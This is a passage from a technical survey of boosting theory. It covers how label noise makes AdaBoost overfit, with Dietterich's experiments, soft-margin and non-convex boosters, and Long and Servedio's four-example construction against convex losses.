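Margin bounds are of no use in this setting, as an example with pure-noise features shows. Suppose there are p features, each a string of random signs unrelated to the labels, and H contains the features and their opposites. By the minimax theorem, a vote's minimum margin cannot exceed the best single rule's average margin when all examples have equal weight. That average is typically at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2p)/n}$, or 0.045 when p and n are both 10,000. Since |H| is 2p, the complexity term of the 1998 bound, without its constants, is then at least $\sqrt{\ln(n)/2}$, which is 2.1 here.

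In Liang and Sur's models the features carry information about the label, but it is spread so thinly across them that the largest minimum margin still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The margin bounds stay vacuous even where the exact error is below 1/2. A positive minimum margin of this size doesn't imply any accuracy either, because with enough noise features, some vote fits completely random labels with margins of this order and is wrong half the time on new data.

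The 1998 margin bound can give a useful limit with a million base classifiers and 10,000 examples if the margins are large. Chinot and colleagues' 2021 claim that margin bounds become meaningless when there are more base classifiers than examples is therefore too sweeping. The bounds fail in Liang and Sur's setting because the margins are tiny.

Chinot and colleagues point out that the exact theory excludes both rules that depend on only a few features and data with only a small share of noisy labels. Under these assumptions, boosting never approaches the true rule, however large n is, and its error is close to 1/2 when features greatly outnumber examples. The theory also takes a fixed list of features as the base classifiers, whereas LightGBM and AdaBoost grow new trees to fit the data.

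When a few features carry most of the information, margins become useful again. For normally distributed features, Chinot and colleagues used the size of the largest minimum margin to prove that the vote disagrees with the true rule on a share of new examples of order

$$\left(\frac{s+k}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where s measures how many features matter and k is the number of wrong training labels. If s + k = 10, and one leaves out the constants and logarithms, this is 0.10 for 10,000 examples and 0.05 for 100,000.

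## Label noise and the cases where boosting overfits

AdaBoost is most prone to overfitting when many training labels are wrong. Researchers usually study this by randomly flipping some of a dataset's labels, which lets them set the noise rate and compare methods on the same data.

### Dietterich's flipped labels

In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) ran AdaBoost for up to 100 rounds and bagging for 200, both with C4.5 trees. On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on eight and significantly worse on one. He then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to wrong ones in nine of the datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

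| Labels flipped | AdaBoost against bagging | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5, 0, 4 | 6, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 5 |
| 5% | 1, 5, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 6, 0, 3 |
| 10% | 1, 6, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 0, 4 |
| 20% | 0, 6, 3 | 3, 6, 0 | 7, 0, 2 |

Flipping one label in twenty was enough to reverse the ranking. Dietterich warned that his significance test finds too many differences, but that could hardly explain such a complete reversal. Some earlier noise experiments had used ensembles of only 11 trees, and he had conjectured that larger ones might overcome the noise, but they did not do so for AdaBoost.

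He looked more closely at "sick", a set of thyroid records, with 560 wrong labels among 2,800 training examples. AdaBoost soon placed half of the total weight on those 560. To see why, suppose a tree predicts every original label correctly. It is wrong only on the flipped examples, so its weighted error is 20% in the first round. If AdaBoost picks this tree, the update raises the flipped examples' share of the weight to exactly 50%, which makes the correct tree no better than guessing. The weak learner then has to find trees that fit the wrong labels. On "sick", the individual trees' test errors rose to about 45%, and AdaBoost went from the best of the methods to the worst.

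Bagging performed much better than AdaBoost under label noise. Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that this is because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, including some mislabelled ones, so the noise makes the trees differ more and the vote cancels more of their errors.

AdaBoost can also overfit without added noise. According to Reyzin and Schapire, Grove and Schuurmans saw the test error rise slightly in some of their extremely long runs while the minimum margin was slowly increasing.

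### Giving up on some examples

On the margin account, AdaBoost does badly with noise because fitting the mislabelled examples reduces the margins of other examples. For instance, two nearly identical emails might have different labels because one is mislabelled. A base classifier that treats them alike adds as much to one margin as it subtracts from the other, so only classifiers that separate the pair can make the sum of the margins positive. If those classifiers hold 10% of the voting weight, the sum is at most 0.2. A positive margin on the mislabelled email then keeps the other email's margin below 0.2, whereas a vote that did not fit the wrong label could give the other email a margin near 1.

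Support vector machines deal with this through a soft margin, which lets some examples fall short of the target margin at a price. Rätsch (2001), in *Robust Boosting via Convex Optimization*, brought the idea to boosting, drawing on joint work with Takashi Onoda and Klaus-Robert Müller. One of his methods solves a linear program,

$$\text{maximise } \theta-\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\sum_t a_t h_t(x_i)\ge\theta-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge0,\quad a_t\ge0,\quad \sum_t a_t=1,$$

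where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which example i falls short and ν is a fraction that the user chooses. For any vote, the best θ makes the objective equal to the average of the νn smallest margins. With ν = 1/n the program maximises the minimum margin, as arc-gv does, and with ν = 1 it maximises the average margin. Another method, a regularised AdaBoost, limits the influence of hard examples. Rätsch reported that his algorithms were highly robust to noise.

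Yoav Freund's BrownBoost goes further and stops fitting examples it has repeatedly misclassified. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) found BrownBoost and a relative, RobustBoost, significantly more resistant to flipped labels than AdaBoost and LogitBoost, and linked this to how the margin distribution changes during training. On small noisy training sets, maximising the margins of the remaining examples worked significantly better than minimising the training error. This is good evidence for the margin-based account of noise, although the results depended critically on a target error rate that the user must set.

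### Four examples that defeat convex losses

On the statistical view, AdaBoost fits noisy data for too long, with a loss that penalises mistakes too heavily. The proposed remedies are to stop earlier, limit the total voting weight, or switch to a loss that penalises mistakes less, such as the logistic loss. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that none of these works in general.

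Their theorem covers every smooth convex loss that falls towards zero as yF(x) grows, including the exponential and logistic losses. For each such loss and any noise rate below one half, they constructed four examples that some vote classifies perfectly. If random noise flips the labels at that rate, the vote that minimises the loss misclassifies two of the four.

The following version uses the exponential loss and a 10% noise rate. Each example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the two base classifiers output these numbers as graded votes. The correct label is always +.

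| Example | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score F(x) at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1.27 |
| "Puller" | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.57 |
| Two identical "penalisers" | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.04 |

The first base classifier gets every example right, with a minimum margin of 0.05. With 10% noise, the expected loss on an example is $0.9e^{-F}+0.1e^{F}$, which is lowest at F = 1.10. To give the penalisers that score, the first base classifier alone would need a voting weight of 22. Each flipped copy of the large-margin example would then have a loss of $e^{22}$, or more than three billion. The first weight therefore has to stay small, and the second base classifier supplies the rest of the score. That classifier raises the puller's score by five times as much as it lowers each penaliser's, so the loss is lowest with weights of 1.27 and 2.01, which misclassify both penalisers.

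Stopping early does not help, because rotating the four points around the origin can move the lowest point of the loss onto one axis. The booster then reaches it in the first round and stays there. Long and Servedio used another dataset to show that limiting the total voting weight also fails. Its margins are so small that every score the limit allows is close to zero, where the loss is almost a straight line. The booster therefore gains as much from enlarging a positive margin as from correcting a mistake, and it misclassifies nearly half of the examples. They assume that the user fixes the limit before seeing the data.

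Soft margins also fail on the four examples. With ν set to 0.1 to match the noise rate, Rätsch's linear program gives the second base classifier about 95% of the voting weight and misclassifies both penalisers.

### How far the theorem reaches

The booster in this construction works with the exact noisy distribution, as if it had unlimited data, and still produces the wrong vote, so the failure is not overfitting. With only two base classifiers, it cannot raise the penalisers' scores enough without also raising the large-margin example's score far too much.

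A richer class H removes this constraint. A decision tree can put each of the four points in its own leaf, so a vote over such trees can score each point independently. Long and Servedio therefore saw no conflict between their result and the consistency theorems for early stopping, which assume that votes over H can approximate the best classifier. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argued that the negative result comes from the restriction to linear separators, not from the losses or the algorithms.

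Label noise also hurts boosting when the base classifiers output only +1 or −1. Long and Servedio generated 100 datasets, each with 4,000 examples and 21 features that take these two values. Before noise was added, a majority vote of the features was always correct. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on mistakes.

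On ordinary data, then, the theorem matters mainly when boosting stumps or a fixed list of features. It does not explain Dietterich's results, because C4.5 trees can isolate single points. It also leaves open whether convex boosters can tolerate noise at low rates that depend on the weak learner's advantage. The theorem does not cover BrownBoost, whose loss is not convex. Other boosters, which build a branching program that sends different examples to different base classifiers, provably tolerate random noise at any rate below one half.

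### Confining the damage

On the averaging view, deep trees make noise less harmful because they fit a wrong label within a small region without affecting predictions around it. Wyner and colleagues tested this on five standard datasets by flipping 5% of the training labels and averaging the results over 50 random splits. The table gives the increase in test error in percentage points.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
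|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Voting | 2.71 | 1.63 | 0.30 |

AdaBoost lost less accuracy than the nearest-neighbour rule on every dataset, and about as much as the random forest on average. But a classifier can also lose little accuracy because it was already inaccurate. On the Haberman data, which record whether patients survived for five years after breast cancer surgery, AdaBoost's error was 34.2% before the label flips, while always predicting survival gives an error of about 26%.

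Dietterich's results are harder to explain on this view, because he also used large trees and still saw bagging beat AdaBoost at a noise rate of 5%. His runs were short by Wyner's standards, so more rounds might have reduced the damage. This is only a partial answer, because 100 rounds were enough to remove most of the damage in Wyner's pure-noise simulation.

Theory supports the claim that fitting wrong labels can be harmless, but mainly when few labels are wrong. Chinot and colleagues proved an error bound for small-step AdaBoost that holds even if an adversary who has seen all the features chooses which labels to flip, but the bound shrinks to zero only if the fraction of flipped labels does. If the true rule depends on about five features and 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the bound is 0.37, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That 5% noise rate is the lowest Dietterich tested.

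Chinot and colleagues acknowledged that regularised methods achieve faster rates under well-behaved noise and do not need the fraction of wrong labels to shrink to zero. Their proof also requires features whose weighted sums rarely fall very close to zero. Random ±1 features break this condition, so the theorem does not cover the simplest model of AdaBoost's usual base classifiers. Stojanovic and colleagues obtained a much slower rate that allows a constant fraction of wrong labels. They also found that, even without noise, the maximum-margin vote does not benefit when the true rule depends on only a few features.

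### Where the predictions differ

Any of the three accounts can explain after the fact why AdaBoost does badly on noisy data. They differ on what should improve it.

| Change to AdaBoost on noisy data | Margin account | Statistical view | Averaging view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run early | No clear prediction | Lower error | Higher error |
| Use larger trees | Depends on whether margins grow enough to offset the complexity | Higher error, unless the features interact | Lower error |
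| Give up on mislabelled examples | Lower error | Lower error | No gain |

Mease and Wyner's simulations tested the first two changes on the same data. In their main design, with 10% of the labels flipped, long runs with larger trees did better. Their critics then found settings where stumps with short steps did better, or where long runs with larger trees got steadily worse. The better method therefore depends on the data source, and none of the accounts predicts which method a given source will favour.

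The evidence for the third change comes from comparisons of AdaBoost with boosters that stop trying to fit some examples, such as BrownBoost and DOOM. Those boosters usually did better, but the comparisons did not include a long run with deep trees, which the averaging view recommends.

Shen and Li's comparison, which used stumps, came closest to testing the remedies side by side. Running AdaBoost for fewer rounds and tuning a limit on the total voting weight each lowered its average error, while the soft-margin linear program did no better than plain AdaBoost. These results favour the statistical view. But the averaging view does not predict that long runs help stumps, and the noise rates of real datasets are unknown.

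Dietterich measured the example weights and the errors of individual trees, but not the margins, so we cannot tell from his data whether the correctly labelled examples lost margin as the noise rate rose. His design would allow a more direct test if someone added soft margins, several stopping times and runs of 1000 rounds, and recorded the margins.
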